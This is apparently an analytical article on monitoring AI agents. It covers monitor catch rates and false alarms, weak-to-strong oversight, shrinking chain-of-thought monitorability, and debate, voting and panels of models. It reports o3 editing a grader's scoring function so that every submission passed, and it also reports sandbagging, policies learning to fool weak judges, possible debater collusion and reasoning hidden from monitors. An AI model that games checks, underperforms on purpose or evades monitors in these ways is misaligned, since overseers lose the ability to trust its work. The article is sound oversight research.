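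Every auditor caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving a programming problem. The model found that its code shared a library with the grader, and it edited the scoring function so that every submission passed. It also explained this in its reasoning.

*AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary by the news site OpenTools, reports that GPT-5 caught 98 per cent of reward hacking and that auditors caught between 71 and 81 per cent of sandbagging. GPT-5 had also been the best monitor in METR's original test, where the top catch rate for reward hacking was 87 per cent. Some of the gain since 2025 must therefore come from differences in the set-up or the choice of transcripts rather than from better models, and a company should expect its own catch rate to differ from both figures.

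Two of the models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Such refusals are a practical risk for any company with one monitor, because oversight would stop if the company upgraded to a newer model that refused and its software treated the refusal as "no flag".

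The audit doesn't show whether a model is more lenient toward agents from its own family. Hall and Thompson raise this question and have begun to study it but have not reported a result. The MALT sandbagging runs can't answer it because they all come from one Claude model. METR's Claude monitors did rather poorly, which METR attributes to a prompt it had not tuned for them. Leniency might also have contributed, but there are no sandbagging runs from another model family for comparison.

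A proper test of whether auditors are lenient towards their own model family needs auditors and agents from at least two families. Suppose a GPT auditor misses 20 per cent of the harms by GPT agents and 12 per cent of those by Claude agents. The auditor may be lenient towards GPT agents, or their harms may be harder to detect. If a Claude auditor also misses 20 and 12 per cent, the second explanation is more likely. If it misses 12 per cent of both, leniency could explain why the GPT auditor's miss rate for GPT agents is 8 points higher.

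### What the rates mean for reviewers

OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so two flags in five are right. That is tolerable for a person who reads flags all day, but the ratio depends on how common misconduct is, as with the supervisor's flags in the earlier example. With a catch rate of 98 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a company would see this ratio if about one transcript in 30 contained misconduct, and most companies would hope for much less misconduct than that.

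The table shows what happens to a company with 10,000 transcripts a day if the two rates stay the same and a person needs ten minutes to look into each flag.

| Transcripts with misconduct | Real catches | False alarms | False alarms per catch | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 327 | 483 | 1.5 | 135 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 495 | 5 | 99 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 51 | 85 hours |
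| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 500 | 510 | 83 hours |

Once misconduct is rare, further improvement in the agents' behaviour hardly reduces the reviewers' work. The company still needs ten or eleven full-time reviewers, and in the last row they spend their whole day finding one real case. In the third row, a company with a single reviewer, who can look into 48 flags in eight hours, would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.4 per cent. METR says its monitors still have significant room for improvement when only very few false alarms are acceptable.

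The layers at OpenAI have to filter out even more records, since fewer than one in ten thousand reached people there. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would flag about one in twenty. Later layers can remove most false alarms, but they also remove some real cases. If two layers each catch 87 per cent of reward hacking and make independent mistakes, 76 per cent of it reaches a person.

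Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misconduct, but are very useful for estimating how common it is. The estimate corrects for the auditor's known error rates, so nobody has to read the flagged transcripts. If the auditor flags a share *f* of all transcripts, catches a share *c* of the bad ones and falsely flags a share *a* of the rest, the share of bad transcripts is (*f* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*). With 600 flags in 10,000 transcripts and the rates above, that share is 1 / 93, or about 1.1 per cent.

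The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate when misconduct is rare. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.5 per cent instead of 5, the same 600 flags would imply a misconduct rate of only about 0.5 per cent. To keep the estimate accurate, a company would have to check a sample of harmless transcripts regularly, because the false-alarm rate will change as the agents' work changes.

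### Weaker monitors and stronger agents

The MALT agents date from 2025 or earlier, so Hall and Thompson's newest auditors were more capable than most of the agents whose work they read. But a company that deploys the best available model as its agent cannot use a monitor more capable than that agent. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works when the overseer is the weaker model in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

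Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between two players and give each an Elo rating, as used in chess. In the usual formula, a player who is *d* points weaker has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), which is 50 per cent for equal players and 9 per cent for a player 400 points behind. Each model gets separate ratings for general ability and for oversight. The oversight rating rises in a straight line with general ability, except that it is flat at both ends, where models are either too weak for a little more intelligence to help or have already mastered the task.

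Because of the upper plateau, a small model is enough for some kinds of monitoring. If it can master checking whether an agent deleted a payment record, for example, a much stronger agent gains no advantage from its extra intelligence. But on tasks that neither the monitor nor the agent has mastered, each gain in the agent's ability puts the monitor further behind.

Engels and colleagues then asked whether a chain of overseers could bridge a large capability gap. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Using more steps makes each one easier but gives the chain more places to fail, since it fails if any step does.

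A simplified version of the model shows the trade-off. Suppose the task favours the overseer by 400 points, perhaps because hiding a harm is harder than finding it. If the overseer is 400 points weaker than the system it oversees, the two are then evenly matched, and oversight in one step succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the figures are 85 per cent for each step and 52 per cent for all four, so two steps work better than one or four. If the task gives the overseer no advantage, splitting the gap into two steps lowers the chance of success from 9 per cent to 6 per cent.

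The real games gave the following success rates for nested oversight across a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about flaws hidden in programs | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. The result for hidden flaws in code, the most relevant to the payment company, is poor and much worse than the catch rates on MALT. The two results are compatible because in the games a stronger player was trying to beat the overseer, while the natural MALT cases are mostly agents taking shortcuts, one of which came with an explanatory comment. The MALT figures are therefore somewhat reassuring for a company worried about careless agents, but the games are more relevant if the concern is a capable agent working against it. However, the games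 are artificial, and an Elo gap is hard to translate into a gap between two actual products.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor did better against a strong agent when the monitor had more computing time. The extra time helped more when the monitor could read the agent's written reasoning. This suggests giving the supervisor more time on changes that are hard to reverse, since it can take longer only when the work can wait.

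### Reasoning that agents don't write down

Many monitors depend on current models writing out their reasoning before they act. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read this reasoning outperform those that read only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Frontier models were "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable" in its tests.

In December 2026, AISI reported that this source of evidence is shrinking. Its researchers tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out their working. According to the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before solved problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. Taylor and colleagues write that many properties that make agents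 monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The 40 minutes are an estimate of how hard the problems are, and the test doesn't measure how often agents leave their reasoning unwritten in everyday work. But few decisions in a coding task need 40 minutes of thought. The refund agent could easily weigh up whether to delete a lookup without writing anything down, and the monitor would then have only the deletion to judge. On METR's evidence, losing the written reasoning matters little for detecting cheats that are visible in the code, but a good deal for detecting deliberate underperformance.

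Ordinary progress seems to be part of what makes models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied what makes models better at reasoning without writing out their steps. One factor was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Models with lower perplexity, which developers aim for, tended to be better at unwritten reasoning. Some changes to the architecture also improved it. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, though they call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

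draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The post also cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times over. More computation before each written word leaves more room for reasoning that no monitor can read, which might help to explain the jump from 6 minutes to 40.

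Developers can recover some of the lost visibility by using more computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability* suggests replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be equally capable and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall. Asking an agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped. A company could reserve both measures for its riskiest work, such as changes to the code that sends payments.

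### The monitor as a single point of failure

A monitor that catches 87 or 98 per cent of harms may miss the rest at random, or it may consistently miss certain kinds. The difference matters a great deal when the monitor is the only check. Suppose an agent cheats three times and the monitor misses 13 per cent of cheats. If the misses are random, all three cheats go uncaught 0.2 per cent of the time. If the monitor always misses certain tricks, such as the slowed-down clock, and each agent sticks to one trick, 13 per cent of agents are never caught. In a group of a hundred agents running the same model, many may well find the same trick. The published tests report averages and don't separate these cases. Rerunning the monitor several times on each transcript it missed would take little effort and would begin to separate them.

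A test on labelled transcripts also assumes that the monitor is running and can see what it needs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for the monitoring of written reasoning to work, one of which is that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold 77 per cent of the time. So a supervisor may fail much more often in use than its catch rate suggests.

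monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test several claims about monitors separately. One is that monitors cover every place where the company uses agents. This is not a formality, because in the incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, according to *Do AI models want to be monitored?*, no reasoning monitor was running on the affected evaluations. Other claims are that the monitors would detect a rogue agent and that the company can trust the monitors themselves. The MALT tests bear only on detection. Trust is a harder matter, since monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and nobody has yet measured leniency within a family well.

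None of these results shows that peers would do better, especially peers that run the same model. But a sole supervisor has no one to notice when it refuses, stops running or repeatedly overlooks the same trick. Planted harms would reveal a refusal or an outage within a day, even without a second monitor, but they would reveal an overlooked trick only if somebody had already thought of it.

The tests are least informative about groups because they score one agent's transcript at a time. In a group, false alarms add up. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per transcript, a project with a hundred honest agents has a 99 per cent chance of at least one flag, so a supervisor that halted the project at any flag would halt nearly every project of that size. Real harms can also become easier to catch. If five agents sandbag together and the monitor independently misses 22 per cent of such transcripts,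 it will miss all five in about one case in 2,000.

Other harms don't show up in any single transcript. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues point out that judges that read one transcript at a time miss failures visible only across several, and that giving an auditing agent a large collection doesn't scale. METR similarly says that detecting sandbagging may require comparing an agent's results across many tasks. The main argument for having a supervisor is that it can see such patterns, but the MALT tests don't measure this ability. A more useful experiment for the payment company would split one harm between two agents, as with the two deleted lookups, and compare a monitor that reads both transcripts together with one that reads them separately.

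## Experiments with debate, voting and panels of models

A company that doesn't trust a single monitor can add more models in at least three ways. Two models can argue before a third, which decides. Several can discuss a case and then vote. Or several can give separate verdicts, which a fixed rule combines. Researchers often call the first two arrangements "debate", but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that they are different methods.

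A debate before one judge is still centralised. If the payment company's judge stops running or accepts a bad argument, the debaters can't correct the failure. Discussions and panels have no single judge, so they depend more on their members making different mistakes.

### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

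In one of their examples, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but can still decide once the argument has narrowed to a point that is easy to assess.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. If Alice gives a false count of the primes below a billion, she must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. Her count for at least one half must then be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 30 steps she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check. In complexity theory, an efficient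 judge of a debate between ideal players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one agent's evidence can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since real debaters aren't ideal players. Bob's strategy, for instance, works only if he knows which count is false.

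Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince a simple classifier by revealing pixels, and with six pixels the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change them. Irving and colleagues stress that debate needs this kind of protection whenever the judge can't see all the evidence.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. One debater argued for the right answer to a question about the story and the other for a wrong one. A tool marked their quotations as verified if the words appeared in the text. Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the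 judge asks it questions.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Consultancy is a rather weak baseline here, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50 per cent. As the models became more persuasive, judges of debates became more accurate, while judges of consultants became less accurate. Debate judges improved because greater persuasiveness helped models more when they argued for the truth.

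A model judge was right 92.5 per cent of the time when it could read the story itself, compared with 76 per cent with debate. So debate helped partly by giving the judge evidence it couldn't otherwise see. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can see the passage.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, where the judge often had the same information as the debaters. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) summarises the result as a general advantage for debate over consultancy, especially when the debaters could choose which answer to defend. But according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no private information.

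How much debate would help the payment company's supervisor depends largely on what the supervisor can read. If it can't get through a hundred transcripts, it is roughly like the judge who hasn't read the story, and two agents that quote the relevant lines could help it a lot. They would probably help less with one short change, because the supervisor can already see the evidence.

### When a critic helps

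Elasky and colleagues studied that second case. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic could then agree or disagree, so it never had to argue against a solution it had assessed as correct. A weaker judge, with access to the problem and the solution, decided whether the solution was correct.

Adding the critic helped in three of five pairs of models. With the main prompts, it raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 points, which is the kind of error that matters for oversight. The judge rejected right solutions about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

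The pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that failed, the judges checked much less after hearing from a critic, and summarised its objection as testimony. This resembles the shirking that Sagan feared from backup guards. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the mechanism is plausible. If a critic objects that the refund code now pays twice when a request arrives twice, the judge will find the fault by sending two requests to a test copy. If it merely notes a difference of opinion, it may well side with the refund agent.

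When a company's critic is better than its supervisor, the usual reason not to let the critic judge is a lack of trust. The best critic may be a new and powerful model whose honesty nobody has established, while the judge is an older model the company trusts more. Debate lets the company use the critic's ability without relying on its honesty.

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal neither helped nor hurt. The company could therefore have one extra model critique each change, or only the changes that affect payments.

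Carro and colleagues obtained less encouraging results on a different kind of question. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about technologies that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41 to 58 per cent. The starting point was low because about half of these people began with a false belief about the topic. Results were mixed for model judges without an assigned belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which may be chance. These claims were harder to check than a program or a puzzle, so the judges had to rely mostly on the arguments.

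### Debate as a way to train models

The tests so far used debate to judge finished answers. Irving and colleagues intended debate for training, where a model that learns from a judge's verdicts may also learn to fool the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. They used a hidden answer key to measure how often the judge was wrong.

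Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the answer. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for training with the answer key. Accuracy also lasted, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

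The judge was still the weak point. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain its objections. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict it. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to cheat faster, but an extra round of rebuttal made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training than they did in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

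Debate also requires the debaters to oppose each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge. In training, the reward gives each debater a reason not to collude. Two deployed copies of one model compete only because their instructions tell them to, so a company that relies on them should occasionally plant a fault and check whether the copy acting as critic reports it.

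### Discussion followed by a vote

Having the models discuss a question and vote, without a judge, removes the single point of failure but is expensive. Ten agents that each answer in three rounds produce thirty answers, and in the later rounds they also read each other's. For the same money or less, a company could ask one model the question thirty times and take the most common answer, or have the model check its own work. A discussion is worthwhile only if it works better than these alternatives.

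In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared discussion with self-correction. Each team consisted of ten copies of one small model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and discussed difficult questions over three rounds. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that the teams often did worse than a single copy working alone, because the agents deferred to one another and settled on shared errors. Larger models might defer less, though the strong agents in Lee and colleagues' tests also lost a little accuracy through discussion.

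Teams of models with unequal abilities can have the same problem. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, accuracy sometimes fell during discussion even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones, because models frequently gave up correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* isolates this effect by having a model answer a question and then showing it invented replies from other agents. Agreement among these replies was more effective at making a model abandon a correct answer than a wrong one.

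Carro and colleagues compared several ways of reaching a group decision. Three or seven model judges read a debate and then either voted separately or discussed it for three rounds. The researchers instructed some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, and the larger side had only one more judge, so the design itself pushed accuracy towards 50 per cent. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, separate votes were right 54 per cent of the time, and requiring the judges to agree lowered this to 44 per cent. Human judges gained most from reading the debate and voting, and discussing it afterwards added nothing.

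The judges' changes of mind help explain the loss. In groups of three copies, a judge who held the minority view after the debate changed its answer 25 per cent of the time during an open discussion, compared with 8 per cent for a judge in the majority. When the group had to agree, minority judges changed their answers 54 per cent of the time and majority judges 5 per cent. Minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer more often than those who were wrong adopted it, even though the judges who were right had reported more confidence. At the payment company, the one reviewer who notices the deleted lookup would also hold a correct minority view. An any-flag rule protects that reviewer's objection only if the reviewer records it before the others can persuade them to drop it.

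There is also good evidence that communication can help. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, communication made the groups more accurate, and agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On political statements, it often moved the groups to the right. Bertalanič and Fortuna also used mathematics problems, so subject matter can't fully explain why their results differ. Part of the explanation may be the choice of comparison, since a group can improve on its own first answers and still do worse than a single model that spends the effort checking its work.

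*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* finds that discussion can also turn small biases shared by individual models into a firm group position, including when models judge other models' work, and that mixing different agents makes the shift less abrupt. Adding members doesn't necessarily help. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, show in a simplified mathematical model that if each agent attends to only a few of the messages it receives, the group's independent information stays below a fixed limit, however large the group becomes.

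### Agreement without checking

A group's agreement is weak evidence if its members have relied on each other instead of looking at the work. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested this with a version of Music Lab, a well-known experiment on human taste. Large populations of agents recommended unfamiliar songs, and some could see how many recommendations each song already had. Those counts set off cascades that made some songs hugely popular, largely regardless of their appeal. The agents were generally far more prone to this than people had been, and their cascades were less likely to correct themselves. A display that reads "14 agents have approved this change" could plausibly have the same effect, although choosing songs is different from reviewing a change for safety.

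Agents can also agree because they have all read the same thing. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents shared a feed of true fragments that together suggested a rumour nobody had verified. Under majority voting, they accepted the rumour more than half the time. Using a judge who could read the original material didn't bring the rate below half. The paper suggests recording which fragments support each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. In the refund case, three reviewers might approve the deletion because all three had read the note calling the lookup redundant. The company could use such a record to see that the approvals all relied on the same unchecked sentence.

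*The Troy Moment* (2026), however, found that groups of coding agents sharing a message board usually checked a colleague's claim before endorsing it. In one group working on the astronomy software Astropy, an agent reported a contradiction in its task, and two agents built on other models each confirmed it for themselves. These agents could open the relevant file, and nobody had planted false claims on the board. The result supports giving reviewers direct access to the code and tests, so that checking takes little more effort than agreeing.

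Discussion also makes disagreement less useful as a warning. A hospital might send a case to a doctor whenever its models disagree. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports that models agree more after consulting each other, but their agreement becomes less useful for deciding which cases need a doctor. It also cites an audit of six medical systems in which discussion suppressed correct minority opinions. The payment company should therefore collect its reviewers' verdicts before any discussion and send a change to a person if those verdicts differ, even if the reviewers later agree.

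### Correlated errors in panels

Even judges that never see each other's verdicts may make the same mistakes. The earlier figure of about 60 per cent for matching wrong answers comes from a 2025 comparison of language models by Kim and colleagues. On questions with four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that the correlation in the same study was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and that it persisted across different providers and architectures. If that trend holds, the models a company would most want on its panel are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

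Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models on a panel make the same errors. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one item.

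Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, this number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The correlation is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. A hundred judges with the same correlation would have 2.5, and adding more could not raise the number above about 2.6. The first five judges supplied 90 per cent of the effective votes that all nine did.

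The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, and on both of them the best single judge beat the panel.

| Questions | Effective votes of nine | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent on the first set. Giving better judges more weight, or using other established methods to combine the votes, recovered at most 11 per cent of the shortfall. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong one time in eleven (29 of 319 items in the first set).

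Some of this overlap may arise because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. If nine models side with a large human minority, all nine count as wrong. However, Kohli adjusted for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained only a small part of the shortfall on the first set. A company that wants to rely on the best single judge has to find out which one that is, and the best judge on one set of cases may not be the best on another.

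*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among ten judges with openly available weights. Together they provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and their errors overlapped whether they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. The paper also describes how easily this overlap misleads a statistical test. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, treating their 1,000 votes as independent observations makes a result look far more certain than it is. A company that reports thousands of approvals from a panel whose members nearly always agree likewise makes its evidence look stronger than it is.

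According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested a panel on reviewing scientific papers, a task closer to code review. Eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 conference submissions. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones.

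Wei and colleagues then asked nine models to decide whether to accept each paper. When given the AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 per cent of papers, compared with 5.8 per cent when given the original human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, since the conference had used them to make its decisions. A fairer test would compare both sets of reviews with something the conference didn't use, such as errors that readers found later.

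### What different models add

The effective number of votes measures how much a panel gains by averaging. It is less informative about a panel that uses the any-flag rule, where even a mediocre reviewer can help. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93.

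This is probably the best argument for mixing models. However, Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a pooled list includes those from every system. All seven errors that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had removed information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Wei and colleagues likewise found that the combined reviews of their eight models missed between a third and a half of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The deleted refund lookup is also an omission. A reviewer who sees the change itself will at least see the deleted lines, but one who reads only the finished code will not.

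Mixing models may also make discussion safer. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of a mixed group of seven judges from 58 to 64 per cent, while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 51 to 48 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance. In the mixed groups, judges in the minority were more likely to change their answer if it was false than if it was true, and the reverse happened among the copies. The researchers also gave the mixed judges different personal backgrounds to play, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change the final accuracy of either kind of group.

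A panel of models from different families may also protect against judges that favour their own family, though the tests of single monitors left open whether judges do this. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested for such favouritism with one judge each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which assessed reviews written by models from the same three companies. The judges were, if anything, slightly harder on their own family's reviews of astrophysics papers, and showed no clear difference on machine-learning papers. The test can't detect a preference that all three judges share, such as a liking for a certain style of prose. It also covered only written reviews, so a monitor might still be lenient towards misconduct by a model like itself.

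However, under a majority rule, weaker models can outvote the best one, as they did in two of Kohli's three tests. Each model also needs its own prompt, threshold and check for refusals, and sending the payment code to more providers raises the risk of a leak. Gradient Institute, which favours varied models, accepts that variety may reduce consistency and efficiency somewhat. A reasonable compromise for the payment company might be to use its best model as the main reviewer and add one or two models from other families that can raise alarms but not outvote it.

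The company can estimate when to stop adding reviewers. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a limit on how many new harms another reviewer of the same kind can be expected to find. Suppose three such reviewers flag changes, people check every flag, and twelve of the confirmed harms were each found by only one reviewer. On average, each reviewer found four harms that the other two missed. A fourth reviewer should also find about four harms that the first two missed, but the third may already have found some of those, so the company can expect the fourth to find at most four new ones. If only one harm in the whole sample had been found by a single reviewer, another reviewer of this kind would hardly be worth its cost.

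The limit doesn't apply to a new kind of reviewer, which might find harms that all the existing ones overlook. *Multi-Agent Screening* proves that when judges share a blind spot, no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one, so the company needs judgments from outside the pool to find such harms. Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimity on an unfamiliar case as a possible warning, and adding human review and rule-based checks to the models' verdicts.

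## Experiments that compare team structures

The debates and panels judged finished work. Other experiments give the same task to several teams organised in different ways and compare the results. Most measure the quality of the work, and a few also measure how much harm it does.

### Error amplification

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same total budget for reasoning. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, task set and structure.

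In the independent teams, agents never communicated, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and cross-checked the results before combining them. Agents in the decentralised teams debated over several rounds until they reached a consensus. The hybrid teams had an orchestrator, and their agents could also talk to one another.

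Kim and colleagues used the agents' written records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They call this measure trace-level error amplification and set it at 1 for a single agent.

| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks solved | Extra turns of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | none |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 58% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 263% |
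| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 515% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 285% |

Independent agents failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2, so the figure of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent agents failed seventeen times as often. The other three structures failed about as often as single agents.

The independent teams also differ from a panel of independent reviewers, because nobody compared the agents' answers. The gap between their amplification of 17.2 and the 4.4 of teams with a central supervisor is therefore mainly evidence for having some kind of check. Teams with peer checks had a higher amplification than centrally supervised teams, at 7.8 against 4.4, but solved slightly more tasks.

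On web research, peer debate raised the success rate by 9.2 per cent over a single agent's, while an orchestrator raised it by 0.2 per cent. Peer debate also did better than the orchestrator on office tasks. The orchestrator did better on financial analysis, with a gain of 80.8 per cent against 74.5 per cent for peer debate. On a planning task that required steps in strict order, every kind of team did much worse than a single agent.

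The orchestrator's clearest advantage was keeping track of information. Agents left out facts established earlier in 8.3 per cent of cases under an orchestrator, 11.2 per cent with peer debate and 24.1 per cent in independent teams. Coordination failures were most common in hybrid teams, which combine an orchestrator with peer debate. Their rate was 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for centralised teams and 3.2 per cent for decentralised ones.

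Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict success from the task, the language model's ability and the measures of coordination. It explained about 37 per cent of the variation in results held back for testing (R² = 0.373), a modest fit. Error amplification was not a significant predictor once the model included the other measures, so it is a poor basis for choosing a team structure. The main experiments used no more than four agents and counted failed tasks rather than misconduct.

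Peer consensus can also weaken the influence of experts. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that agents that organise themselves tend to average the views of experts and non-experts, and do so more in larger teams. This lowered their performance but made them more robust to adversarial agents. In the payment company, the ledger agent knows why the lookup was there, but its view might be averaged with those of agents that don't.

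### The sepsis task

Srinivasan and colleagues chose a task in which saving money conflicts with safety. Agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The researchers told the agents to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

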